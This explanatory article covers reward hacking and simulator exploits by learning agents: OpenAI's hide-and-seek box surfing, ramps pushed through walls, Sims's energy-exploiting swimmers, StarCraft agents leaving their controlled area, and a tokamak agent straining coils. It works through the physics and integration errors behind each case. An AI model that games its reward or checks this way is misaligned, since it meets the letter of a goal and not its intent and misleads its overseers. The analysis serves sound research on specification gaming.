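# Why AI problem-solving is hard to predict: unexpected solutions found by learning agents in simulated physics

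## What does it mean to predict an agent that learns in a simulated world?

In 2019 the programmer Code Bullet set a simulated humanoid robot made of blocks to learn to walk by trial and error. The robot learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, helped by a fault in the simulated physics.

An agent here is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Much of its training takes place in simulation, because real machines are slow, expensive and breakable. Researchers have recorded many results like the sliding robot, which appears in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind that draws on a collection of about 60 such cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 more accounts from across machine learning. People often conclude from these cases that the behaviour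 of capable AI systems is hard to forecast. Whether that is true depends on what one is trying to forecast and at what point, and answering either question requires some background on how the training works.

### Training by score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of a walking robot's joints. Its policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, outputs an action, such as a set of forces at those joints. The simulation moves forward a little, and a reward function, a formula written by the designer, calculates a number from what happened. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the process repeats with the new policy. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and training can take a very large number of them.

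Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, state the aim formally. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now. The algorithm therefore judges an action by the whole discounted stream of reward that follows it. Nothing else enters the sum. A designer may take it for granted that a robot should walk on its feet, but this affects training only if it changes one of the rewards or the range of things that the simulation allows.

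An evolutionary algorithm reaches a high score differently. It starts with a population of candidates, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. For a legged robot, a natural fitness function is the distance it walks before it falls (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). The algorithm needs only that one number per candidate and doesn't have to work out which action produced it. In some experiments, the shape of the body evolves along with the policy that controls it, so the designer has even more to foresee.

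### What a physics engine computes

A simulated world runs on a physics engine, software that computes motion, contact and force in small steps of simulated time. *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides each time step into three stages. The engine finds bodies that touch or overlap, computes the contact forces that hold them apart and supply friction, and then moves everything forward to the next instant.

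The documentation of MuJoCo, an engine in wide use for research on learning agents, gives the mathematics. According to MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, the engine solves a relative of Newton's second law,

M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

in which M holds the masses and inertias, a the accelerations, c gravity and the forces that come from rotation, τ the motors and other applied forces, and Jᵀf the forces from contacts and similar constraints. Once the engine has a, the simplest standard method for moving forward is two additions. The new velocity is the old velocity plus h·a, and the new position is the old position plus h times the new velocity, where h is the length of the time step.

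The engine computes nothing between one step and the next. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, a body travelling at 5 metres per second advances in jumps of 5 centimetres, so a small, fast object can be on one side of a thin wall at one step and on the other side at the next. *CENIC* (2025) lists objects passing through each other, and objects rattling, among the known problems of engines built this way. A shorter time step reduces the error but slows the simulation, which matters because training can require billions of calls to the simulator, as estimated in *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023).

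Contact is the hardest part to simulate. Le Lidec and colleagues list three laws that rigid bodies should obey. First, contact forces can push but never pull, and they vanish when the bodies separate. Second, friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together. Third, when surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the sliding. Satisfying all three laws at once for many contacts is difficult to compute, and most engines relax at least one. MuJoCo's method relaxes the first law when surfaces slide, so sliding bodies act on each other across a small gap. The gap equals the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of one metre per second, the gap is 5 millimetres.

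MuJoCo's developers dispute that this is simply a defect. They argue that real materials give a little under pressure, so a model with soft contacts should break the strict law for rigid contacts. The MuJoCo documentation describes the rival methods as "different approximations to physical reality". Le Lidec and colleagues themselves leave open whether the gap matters for robotics. For forecasting, it is enough that both sides treat the methods as approximations. Engines also leave out a good deal. Aljalbout and colleagues mention robot limbs that bend under load, batteries whose voltage sags, and parts that wear. Some widely used engines began in animation and games, where, as Borse and colleagues note, motion mainly had to look right.

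The learning algorithm cannot distinguish a law of nature from an artefact of the software, because both are just part of what turns the agent's actions into reward. Some of the best-known unexpected solutions draw energy from numerical errors in the simulation.

### Specification gaming and simulator exploits

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without any stacking.

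The simulated physics worked correctly in the Lego case, but the sliding robot relied on a fault in the simulation. A simulator exploit is specification gaming that relies on an error or an unrealistic rule in the simulated world. Krakovna and colleagues count this as a specification problem even if the designer asked for the right thing and the software was buggy, because they use "task specification" broadly to include the training environment as well as the reward. On their view, Code Bullet's task was misspecified because it rested on a wrong assumption about the simulated physics. Such assumptions are seldom explicit and more often concern details that never occurred to the designer. The article gives a parallel from outside simulation, in which the designers of a system for directing traffic assume, without thinking about it, that the software behind the road network has no security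 holes.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments, but concede that the border is fuzzy. In one of their cases, researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over the units, fought fairly well, and earned reward for the agents. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flawed environment because the researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary. If the researchers had instead subtracted reward for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have been classed as a flawed reward. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a designer who finds nothing wrong with the reward function still needs to check the environment.

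### Four things one might predict

Someone who calls an agent unpredictable may mean that it is hard to predict its score, its general strategy, its exact actions, or whether people will find the result acceptable. A forecast can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

The score is often the easiest thing to predict, because training is meant to raise it. In the StarCraft case, Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the rewards were going up and that the team took this to mean the agents were learning to fight. They were right about the direction of the score but wrong about the strategy, and the rising score probably made the mistake harder to notice. They saw that units were running off the field only when they looked at the agents' behaviour.

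People can sometimes predict that an agent will succeed without being able to predict its exact actions. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Go players learn early to play that move only on the third or fourth line, and some spectators thought the operator had misplaced the stone. A spectator could have correctly predicted that AlphaGo would win without foreseeing move 37. This is called Vingean uncertainty, which means not knowing which actions a more capable agent will take, even when one can predict that it will reach its goal. For a simulated body, the exact actions are long lists of joint forces, which hardly anyone would want to forecast. People predict strategies instead, such as walking or stacking, and the simulated agents in this chapter did not follow the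 strategies people expected.

Acceptability is a different kind of question because it depends on standards that may not appear in the score at all. Dharna and colleagues report a case from nuclear fusion, in which an agent learned to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which physicists on the project had thought impossible. It did so partly by using coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the agent had found a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again, so the team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it. In simulation, an unacceptable result can be harder to notice. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an "objective gap" in which, for example, a simulated robot gets credit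 for inserting a part to the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

A developer can forecast trouble without knowing what form it will take. According to Dharna and colleagues, most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. Such a developer could have expected something odd from a well-known hide-and-seek experiment without guessing that the agents would ride around on boxes. A strange strategy is also not necessarily a bad one. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block and move 37 on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say they have no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

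### Before training and after it

All four forecasts become much easier once training is over. A finished policy is a fixed rule, so anyone who has it can run it in the simulator and observe its score, strategy and actions. A person who knows the task can then judge whether the result is acceptable. MuJoCo's computation is deterministic, so the same starting state and actions should produce the same motion again.

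Watching a policy run in simulation shows only how it behaves in the situations somebody thought to try. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy too closely fitted to its training conditions may fail unpredictably when it starts from a slightly different state. Watching the simulation also reveals little about how the policy will perform on a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality, |J_sim − J_real|. This gap may be very large for a policy whose simulated score depends on inaccuracies in the physics engine.

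Before training, there is no policy to run, so the forecaster must work out what a long search will find from the reward function, the simulator and the learning algorithm. Although all three are code written in advance, reading them carefully may not be enough. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result from theoretical computer science that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The point is sound, but it concerns programs in general and does not show that any particular training run lacks features a careful person could foresee. For example, a designer who cannot say what gait will emerge may still notice that the reward function contains nothing about feet.

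Most of the surprises in the literature are of this earlier kind. Researchers expected one result, trained the agent, and found another. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", whether those expectations came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They acknowledge that this makes surprise subjective, because the expectations are the experimenter's own. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened, and ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who missed what now looks obvious. That is fair, but experimenters are much better witnesses to their own surprise than to whether somebody else would have predicted the outcome.

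A case from quantum optics, again in Dharna and colleagues, shows the difference. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the components in his laboratory and searched for complex forms of entanglement, a correlation between particles that has no everyday counterpart. He gave it two sources of photon pairs, each with three correlated states, and assumed that the entanglement could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a state with ten. Krenn had a definite number in mind beforehand, so a vague memory of what he expected can't explain his surprise. But after several days of discussion with his supervisor, he learned that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which he had not known about. A colleague who knew the technique might have doubted the limit of nine, though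 by Krenn's account no one had yet connected it with entanglement.

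## What did the hide-and-seek agents do that their makers did not expect?

At the AI company OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, they write that they originally expected the fourth strategy the agents found to be the last. The agents then found two more, including the ride on top of a box that made the experiment famous.

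### The rules of the game

The team wanted to know whether competition alone would lead agents to use objects as tools. Each game pitted one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a square arena simulated in MuJoCo. The arena had fixed walls and rooms, plus three to nine boxes and some ramps that the agents could move. The layout changed randomly between games.

Each game lasted 240 moves. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena. On each remaining move, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost reward for going too far outside the play area, but they received nothing for touching a box or climbing a ramp.

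An agent could move itself, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place, all at the same time. It moved by applying a force to its body and turned by applying a twist. A grabbed object stayed bound to the agent until the agent let go, and a locked object could be unlocked only by the team that had locked it. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory, and received no information about objects behind it or hidden from view.

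Two of these rules are important later. The movement force acted directly on an agent's body, without legs or wheels, and agents could still climb a locked object, but they could not move it.

### How self-play creates new tasks

The agents learned by self-play, competing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In the main runs, hiders and seekers shared one set of learned parameters, but each agent chose its actions separately.

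In self-play, the best strategy can change even when the reward function stays fixed. The hiders' expected total reward depends on both teams' policies, and the hiders are trained to maximize it while the seekers are trained to minimize it. If the seekers' policy never changed, the hiders would face an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and would stop improving once they had a good solution. But when the seekers learn to climb over walls, a shelter that used to earn the hiders +1 on every move starts to earn −1, so the hiders have a new problem to solve.

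The "autocurricula" in the paper's title are sequences of tasks that learners create for each other in this way. A designer who trains a single agent usually has to supply harder tasks by hand, but in hide-and-seek the opponents supplied them. This makes the outcome harder to predict, because a forecaster has to work out the best reply to a strategy that does not exist yet, and then the best reply to that reply.

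Self-play does not always produce new strategies. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which no amount of self-play will make a player better than chance. For new strategies to emerge, the game must have more of them to find, and the agents must be able to reach them by small improvements on what they already do.

The team also tested whether agents would discover the same behaviour without opponents. In a comparison described in OpenAI's post on the experiment, the researchers rewarded agents in the arena for reaching situations they had seldom visited. One version considered only the positions of the boxes when counting visits, and another considered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. These agents had the boxes and ramps needed to build shelters, but without competition they had no reason to build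 them, and they moved objects around without any apparent direction. Their handling of objects became less meaningful as the count included more information.

The teams' scores did not reliably show whether they were improving, because one team's gain was the other's loss. A level score could mean that neither team was learning or that both were learning equally fast. The researchers therefore tracked other measurements, such as how far boxes and ramps moved and how many objects the hiders had locked by the end of the preparation phase. Sudden changes in these measurements marked new strategies.

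### Six strategies in 458 million games

At first the agents moved randomly. Then the hiders learned to run away and the seekers learned to chase them, but neither side used the objects much. The table shows roughly how many episodes it took for each later strategy to appear. The first four counts come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine. Quanta puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million episodes, slightly later than Baker and colleagues do.

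| Stage | New strategy | Team that gained | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running and chasing | Both | Early training |
| 2 | Building forts | Hiders | 25 million |
| 3 | Climbing in with ramps | Seekers | 100 million |
| 4 | Locking ramps out of reach | Hiders | 110 million |
| 5 | Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| 6 | Locking the boxes first | Hiders | 458 million |

The hiders built a fort by dragging boxes together and locking them during the preparation phase. If the arena had a room, they could block its entrances with boxes instead. The seekers could not unlock the boxes, so they could not get in until they learned to push a ramp against the wall, climb it and drop inside.

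The hiders responded by using part of the preparation phase to move the ramps, usually to the edge of the play area, where they locked them in place. Quanta Magazine also pictures hiders keeping ramps inside their fort. There was often too little time for both hiders to move the ramps and still finish a shelter. According to a news report republished by the World Economic Forum (2019), one hider prepared the fort while the other moved the ramps. Nobody had written a rule about dividing the work. The whole team received the reward, so a hider that spent its time on a distant ramp still benefited.

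This defence appeared only about 10 million episodes after the attack it countered. The next strategy took another 270 million episodes, more than twice as many as all the training up to that point. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box in place before they built anything.

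Bowen Baker told Inverse, an online magazine, that the agents played nearly 500 million games within five days. That is more than a thousand games a second, so a researcher could have watched only a tiny fraction of them.

### What the researchers had expected

The team wrote in its paper that it originally believed defence against ramps would be "the last stage of emergence in this environment". This is better evidence of surprise than most accounts of strange solutions contain, because it names a specific stage and the agents went past it. But it is a recollection, published with the result that refuted it, and the team had not given anyone a forecast beforehand.

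The seekers used the locked ramp where it stood, at the edge of the arena. They moved a box to the ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode the box back to the fort. The belief that they had run out of options was reasonable, because they needed a ramp to get over a wall and only the hiders could unlock this one. But it assumed that a ramp is useful only next to the fort.

Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted running, chasing and fort building, and that none of the first four strategies surprised them. Being unsurprised doesn't mean they predicted all four, but they had a fair idea of how the game would develop for its first 110 million episodes. They did not foresee box surfing. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told the magazine. The last stage, locking the boxes, was hard to foresee only because surfing was, since anyone who had seen a seeker arrive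 on a box could have guessed how the hiders should respond.

Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI firm Nnaisense, was less impressed. He asked whether such results should surprise anyone after agents had already invented strategies in the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. He was questioning whether the experiment advanced the field, but his point also matters for prediction, because the earlier results gave reason to expect some new strategy, though not box surfing in particular.

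### How box surfing works

A seeker rides a box by combining two actions, grabbing and moving. It first drags a box to the locked ramp, since the boxes are too high to climb without one. It goes up the ramp and onto the box, grabs the box, and uses its ordinary movement action. Because the grab binds the seeker to the box, they slide across the floor together. The seeker can now look over walls as it travels, and it can reach the shelter and get in.

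Baker and colleagues explain that the movement action applies a force to the agent whether or not the agent is on the ground. The grab action passes that force to the box. The environment's code lets an agent grab an object that is close enough, even one directly underneath it.

A little arithmetic shows why the grab is necessary. Suppose that the agent has mass m, the box has mass M, and friction has the same coefficient μ everywhere. An agent that merely stands on the box can drag it only by friction, with a force of at most μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The floor can hold the box back with a force of up to μ(m + M)g, which is always larger. The box therefore stays where it is and the agent slides off. Once the agent grabs the box, friction between the two no longer limits what the agent can pass on. If F is the movement force, the pair accelerates at

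a = F/(m + M) − μg

as long as F is greater than μ(m + M)g. A strong enough agent can slide a box along the floor while standing on it.

Nobody could do this with a real crate. By Newton's third law, someone who stands on a crate, grips it and strains forward pushes the crate backward exactly as hard as it pushes them forward. The two forces cancel for the person and crate taken together. To move steadily across the floor, the pair needs a force from outside, such as a friend pulling on a rope or the floor pushing back against a pole.

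The force that moves a simulated agent pushes it forward without pushing anything else backward. This makes little visible difference while the agent is on the floor, because a real walker also gets a forward push from the ground, and the missing backward push would have gone into the floor. It matters when the agent is standing on something that can slide. The agents moved this way from the first game, and for hundreds of millions of games it looked like ordinary walking.

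### An engine bug or a rule of the game?

Accounts of the experiment differ on what the seekers exploited. Dharna and colleagues say the seekers learned to exploit "a bug in the physics simulator". They support this with OpenAI's own explanation, which attributes the exploit to the agents' "actuation mechanism", the way they produce movement, adding "in MuJoCo" in brackets. The news report republished by the World Economic Forum calls surfing "an unintended feature of the game world".

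The news report is closer to the truth. In the equation of motion that MuJoCo solves, the movement force is part of τ, the term for motors and other applied forces. The grip is a constraint, and its force is part of Jᵀf. Both are ordinary parts of the engine. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists the motor among its actuators and the weld, the kind of constraint the grab action uses, among its standard constraints. The researchers specified a force that acts on the agent anywhere and a bond between agent and box, and MuJoCo correctly computed the resulting motion.

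Box surfing would still work in a perfect physics engine, with no rounding errors and an exact treatment of contact, because the unrealistic force is part of the environment's rules. A rule that switched off the movement force whenever an agent left the ground would stop the surfing, even in a crude engine. Baker and colleagues seem to have taken a similar view. Their closing discussion lists surfing as an exploit of small inaccuracies in the design of the environment, and mentions inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately.

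Surfing is still a simulator exploit, since that term covers unrealistic rules as well as errors. An error deep inside a physics engine may be invisible to the people who use it, but the rule behind surfing was part of the team's own design. Anyone who asked what happens when an agent grabs the box under it could have worked out the answer on paper. It is harder to think of that question beforehand, because the rules allow a great many combinations of actions and only a few of them lead to anything interesting.

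It is also debatable whether surfing was a failure. The seekers were using tools, as the researchers had hoped, to find hiders, which they were rewarded for doing. Dharna and colleagues argue that the designers wanted strategies that a human player might try and that did not rely on flaws in the simulated physics. But Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was "exciting" when surfing appeared. In its post, OpenAI includes surfing among the strategies that the team "did not know our environment supported", and elsewhere lists it as a surprising behaviour alongside some more obvious exploits.

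### Running away and misusing ramps

The simplest unexpected strategy was to leave the play area. According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena in the first versions of the game had no boundary, and the hiders learned to use their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The seekers could never see them, so the hiders always won. But OpenAI wrote, in text reproduced by the technology news site Packt Hub, that hiders learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run endlessly with it if there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

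The two accounts may describe different versions of the game, since the designers added both outer walls and a penalty. The object is probably the same in each, because some of the boxes were long enough to serve as walls. Either way, the physics worked correctly. The designers had assumed that the game would stay within a bounded area, but the hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, which they could do by running away behind a shield.

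The hiders also found a more permanent way to keep ramps from the seekers. If they pushed a ramp into the corner of the arena at just the right angle, it went through the wall and was gone for the rest of the game. This happened because the physics engine mishandled the contact between the ramp and the wall. Quanta Magazine reported that the simulator ruled out real-world impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. That was what the designers intended, and it was probably true of most collisions.

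Seekers could also launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to OpenAI's report, which Packt Hub reproduces. OpenAI explains the launch in less detail than box surfing, so it is less clear which part of the simulation caused it.

Hiders can keep ramps away from seekers by removing or defending them. A forecaster could have predicted that hiders would try to do this, but the method they would use depended on details of how simulated objects made contact at particular angles, which the researchers had no reason to study before the agents made use of them.

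### Guarding food by trapping the seekers

The team also tried other goals in the same kind of arena. In one variant, described in the paper's appendix, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They shut the seekers in a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, so they did not need the obvious defence of fencing the food in with boxes. Hiders in the main game had used a similar fence to protect themselves.

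This solution relies on the preparation phase, when the hiders can use the arena freely while the seekers stand still, and not on faulty physics. The rules stop the seekers from moving but don't protect them from what happens around them, though a designer is likely to think of the phase as time for building defences. A corner suits the purpose because the arena's walls already close two of its sides.

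The variant is useful for studying prediction because the agents had much the same sort of bodies, objects and actions as before. A person who had watched them build shelters for millions of games might confidently have forecast that they would build one around the food. The agents did keep the food safe, but they didn't put the boxes where that person would have expected.

### What was regular and what depended on the set-up

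Baker and colleagues saw agents reach all six stages of strategy in each of three independent training runs, which had different random starting points. Agents trained with separate parameters instead of a shared set also reached all six stages, though they needed more games. Three runs are too few to show how often a rarer strategy might appear, but they suggest that a researcher who had seen one run could have predicted the main strategies of the next.

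The number of stages the agents went through depended heavily on how varied the arenas were. They went through all six when features such as the number of agents, the boxes and the walls were fully randomised, but only two with the least randomisation that the team tested. Baker and colleagues give these results in a table in the appendix. The agents had the same actions in both cases, so the force that makes surfing possible was always available, but agents in the least varied arenas never got as far as using it.

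A likely explanation is that agents in a fixed arena can learn one routine that works there and then have little reason to change it. In a varied arena, a routine that depends on a particular wall or box soon fails, so the agents need more general skills, such as moving any box to any place. A seeker needs the same skills to bring a box to a ramp.

Whether agents reached the fourth stage, ramp defence, also depended on batch size, the amount of experience the learning algorithm collects before each update to the policy. OpenAI reports that agents trained with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached that stage within the number of episodes (games) allowed. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches made training take far fewer hours but did not greatly reduce the number of episodes required. At the standard batch size of 64,000, agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp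 defence. That is somewhat more than the 110 million episodes in the account of the six stages, so the episode counts are best read as rough guides.

The agents' skills were also narrower than their play suggested. The team gave trained hide-and-seek agents new tasks, such as building a shelter or arranging boxes according to a plan, and compared them with agents that had started from scratch or had learned by exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but only modestly. OpenAI notes that the agents could clearly place objects precisely during a game, but could not use that skill elsewhere after a little further training. An observer who was surprised by surfing and then expected the agents to be resourceful in general would have gone from underestimating them to overestimating them.

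All of this makes the team's original belief seem more reasonable than the famous video does. If the researchers had stopped training at 300 million episodes, ramp defence would have been the last stage. With the smaller batches, the agents would not have reached that stage, and with the least varied arenas they would have stopped after two strategies.

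## How do agents exploit errors in a physics engine?

Unlike box surfing, many well-known tricks would fail in a perfect physics engine because they rely on errors in the engine's calculations. For example, an engine may add a little energy at every time step or detect a collision too late. These errors are usually too small to see in ordinary motion, but an agent exploits them by moving in a way that makes them large. A forecaster who knows the kind of error can therefore predict a good deal about how the agent will move.

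Much of the evidence comes from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Its co-authors include Karl Sims, Nick Cheney and Robert Feldt, who ran three of the best-known experiments, so their accounts are first-hand, although Sims and Feldt did the work more than twenty years before the collection appeared.

### Free energy from the integration method

In 1994 Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. A small neural network set the forces at each creature's joints and evolved together with its body. In some runs Sims scored the creatures on how fast they swam through simulated water. Some reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies.

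The cause was the simulator's integration method, which is how it moves everything forward in time. Lehman and colleagues say that the simulator at first used "a simple Euler method", which worked well for typical motion but built up errors when the motion was fast. In its plainest version, explicit Euler, the method moves each body at its starting velocity for the whole time step, even if that velocity should change during the step.

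A weight on a spring is the easiest way to see what goes wrong. Let x be the weight's displacement and v its velocity. The spring pulls it back with an acceleration of −ω²x, where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. For each kilogram, the energy is

E = ½v² + ½ω²x²

and on a real spring without friction it never changes. Explicit Euler replaces x with x + hv, and v with v − hω²x, where h is the length of the time step. When these new values go into the formula for the energy, the terms that contain both x and v cancel, which leaves

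new E = (1 + ω²h²) × old E

The factor is always greater than 1, so the weight gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its swing. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, it gains 1 percent per step. After 240 steps, or just under four oscillations, the weight has about eleven times the energy it started with. A spring that oscillates ten times more slowly gains only about 2.4 percent over the same 240 steps, which a person watching the simulation would hardly notice.

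The formula doesn't describe Sims's swimmers exactly, because their joints were driven. But a similar error arises whenever a body part changes direction within a few time steps. On the spring, this error grows with the square of the frequency. That probably explains why the creatures twitched small parts, since light parts can be shaken quickly with little force. The creatures could then push against the water with energy that their simulated muscles hadn't supplied.

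Sims patched the exploit. The version of the simulator he published used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which samples the motion at several points within each step and adjusts the step length based on an estimate of the error. On the spring with ω = 10, a classic fourth-order Runge–Kutta method loses about three millionths of the energy over 240 steps. Halving the time step would have helped much less, because explicit Euler would still have more than tripled the energy over the same 2.4 seconds.

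Once the exploits were gone, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also includes a reel of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating, so readers don't have to rely only on written recollections. The twitching swimmers may have been the easiest of the famous exploits to foresee. A few lines of algebra show that energy grows under explicit Euler, and the fitness function rewarded speed. A specialist in numerical methods who knew both facts could have guessed that some creatures would evolve to twitch.

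In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on a commercial physics engine from MathEngine, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. They rewarded creatures for movement, and some evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve in steps of that length. The part of the engine that holds joints together failed to find a solution, so the software calculated wrong velocities and the body parts flew apart in random directions. A creature that bursts this way may move a long way, so a score based on movement could easily favour it.

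Taylor and Massey had already tried to limit the forces at the joints. They then counted the physics engine's warnings, checked for very high velocities, and stopped simulating any creature that exploded or set off too many warnings. A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable but also slower, and a run already took four to eight hours. After trying other engines, they concluded that weaknesses in physics engines "will almost inevitably be encountered" in evolutionary work. They could predict that creatures would find weak points, but they needed general checks because they could not list those weak points beforehand.

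### Collisions that return too much energy

Sims also wanted creatures that could jump. Some learned to knock the corners of two of their body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims patched this too, though Lehman and colleagues don't say how.

A physics engine moves simulated bodies in discrete time steps, so two bodies may already overlap when the engine first detects a collision. The engine then has to push them apart, and if it pushes too hard, they separate with more energy than they had before the collision.

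Suppose a 1 kg body is moving straight down at 5 metres per second, without gravity, and just touches the floor at the start of a time step of 0.02 seconds. There is no overlap yet, so the engine applies no force and the body travels 0.1 metres into the floor. At the next step the engine pushes back like a stiff spring, with 10,000 newtons for every metre of overlap, or 1,000 newtons in this case. Over 0.02 seconds this force changes the body's velocity by 20 metres per second, from 5 downwards to 15 upwards. If the engine updates the velocity before the position, the same step carries the body 0.3 metres upwards and clear of the floor. Its kinetic energy has risen from 12.5 to 112.5 joules.

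A real spring of that stiffness would have stopped the body after 5 centimetres and sent it back at 5 metres per second. The simulated floor let it sink twice as deep without resistance, then applied the force for that depth over a whole step. The rebound speed depends strongly on the step length. In the same calculation, the body rebounds at exactly 5 metres per second with a step of 0.01 seconds and at 40 metres per second with a step of 0.03 seconds.

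Cheney and his colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots built from flexible cells. To save computation, their simulator chose the length of its time step according to the number of cells. It treated large robots as less stable and simulated them in short steps, while small robots got long ones. Evolution could therefore lengthen the time step by removing cells, and it reduced the robots to only a few. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, and the engine pushed them out with too much force, which made the robots vibrate quickly across the ground.

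The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, which takes energy out of each bounce. It raised the minimum size of a robot so that evolution could no longer remove so many cells. It also adjusted how the time step was calculated to reduce how far the cells sank.

This exploit was harder to foresee than Sims's swimmers because it required two pieces of software that were each reasonable on their own. Many simulators push overlapping bodies apart, and it is sensible to use less computation for simple bodies. Someone who tested the contact code on a large robot would have seen it work properly. To predict the vibrating robots, a person had to notice that evolution controlled the body, that the body determined the time step, and that the time step determined the strength of the bounce.

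Lehman and colleagues give a less complete explanation of a case from NERO, a 2005 video game in which robots evolve during play. Players put walls around the robots to teach them to get past obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine, and once the team closed the loophole, the robots went round the walls as intended. The robots evolved the wiggle consistently, so a developer who had seen it in one run could have predicted it in the next without understanding the bug.

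### Contact errors in recent robotics

Roboticists have since measured how contact errors affect learning. *Midas* (2022) uses the task of putting a peg into a hole to compare Bullet, an established physics engine, with a new simulator that never lets objects intersect. After about 20 rounds of training, the policy trained in Bullet succeeded about 75 percent of the time, and in many of its successes the peg visibly cut into the container. The policy trained in the new simulator succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, even though its peg could not cut into the container.

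*IndustReal* (2023) keeps the imperfect engine and changes what the agent learns from. Its training method measures how deeply the simulated parts overlap during each episode. If the overlap exceeds 1 millimetre, the method ignores the reward from that episode. Otherwise, it uses the depth to weight the reward. Of the versions tested on a peg-insertion task, this combination was best at both avoiding overlaps and learning the task. Both results come from the same kind of task, so they may not hold for walking or swimming. But they suggest that exploits can hinder learning even when success rate is the only measure.

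Physics engines still make contact errors large enough to decide the outcome of a test. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies on simulated benchmarks. In one episode, a policy named LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

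Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to a fixed threshold in PhysX, the engine behind the benchmark. When PhysX calculates the distance between two objects, it ignores triangles that are too small to be reliable. The threshold corresponded to an area of about 1.7 square centimetres, which was too large for the small pieces that made up the basket's thin wall. The engine therefore calculated typical overlaps of 21.5 millimetres between cans and baskets that were not touching. It then removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

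The false contacts that the team had traced disappeared with the much smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. A shorter time step reduces the bounce in the falling-body example, but it would not have fixed this problem, because the engine would have had to move the can just as far in less time.

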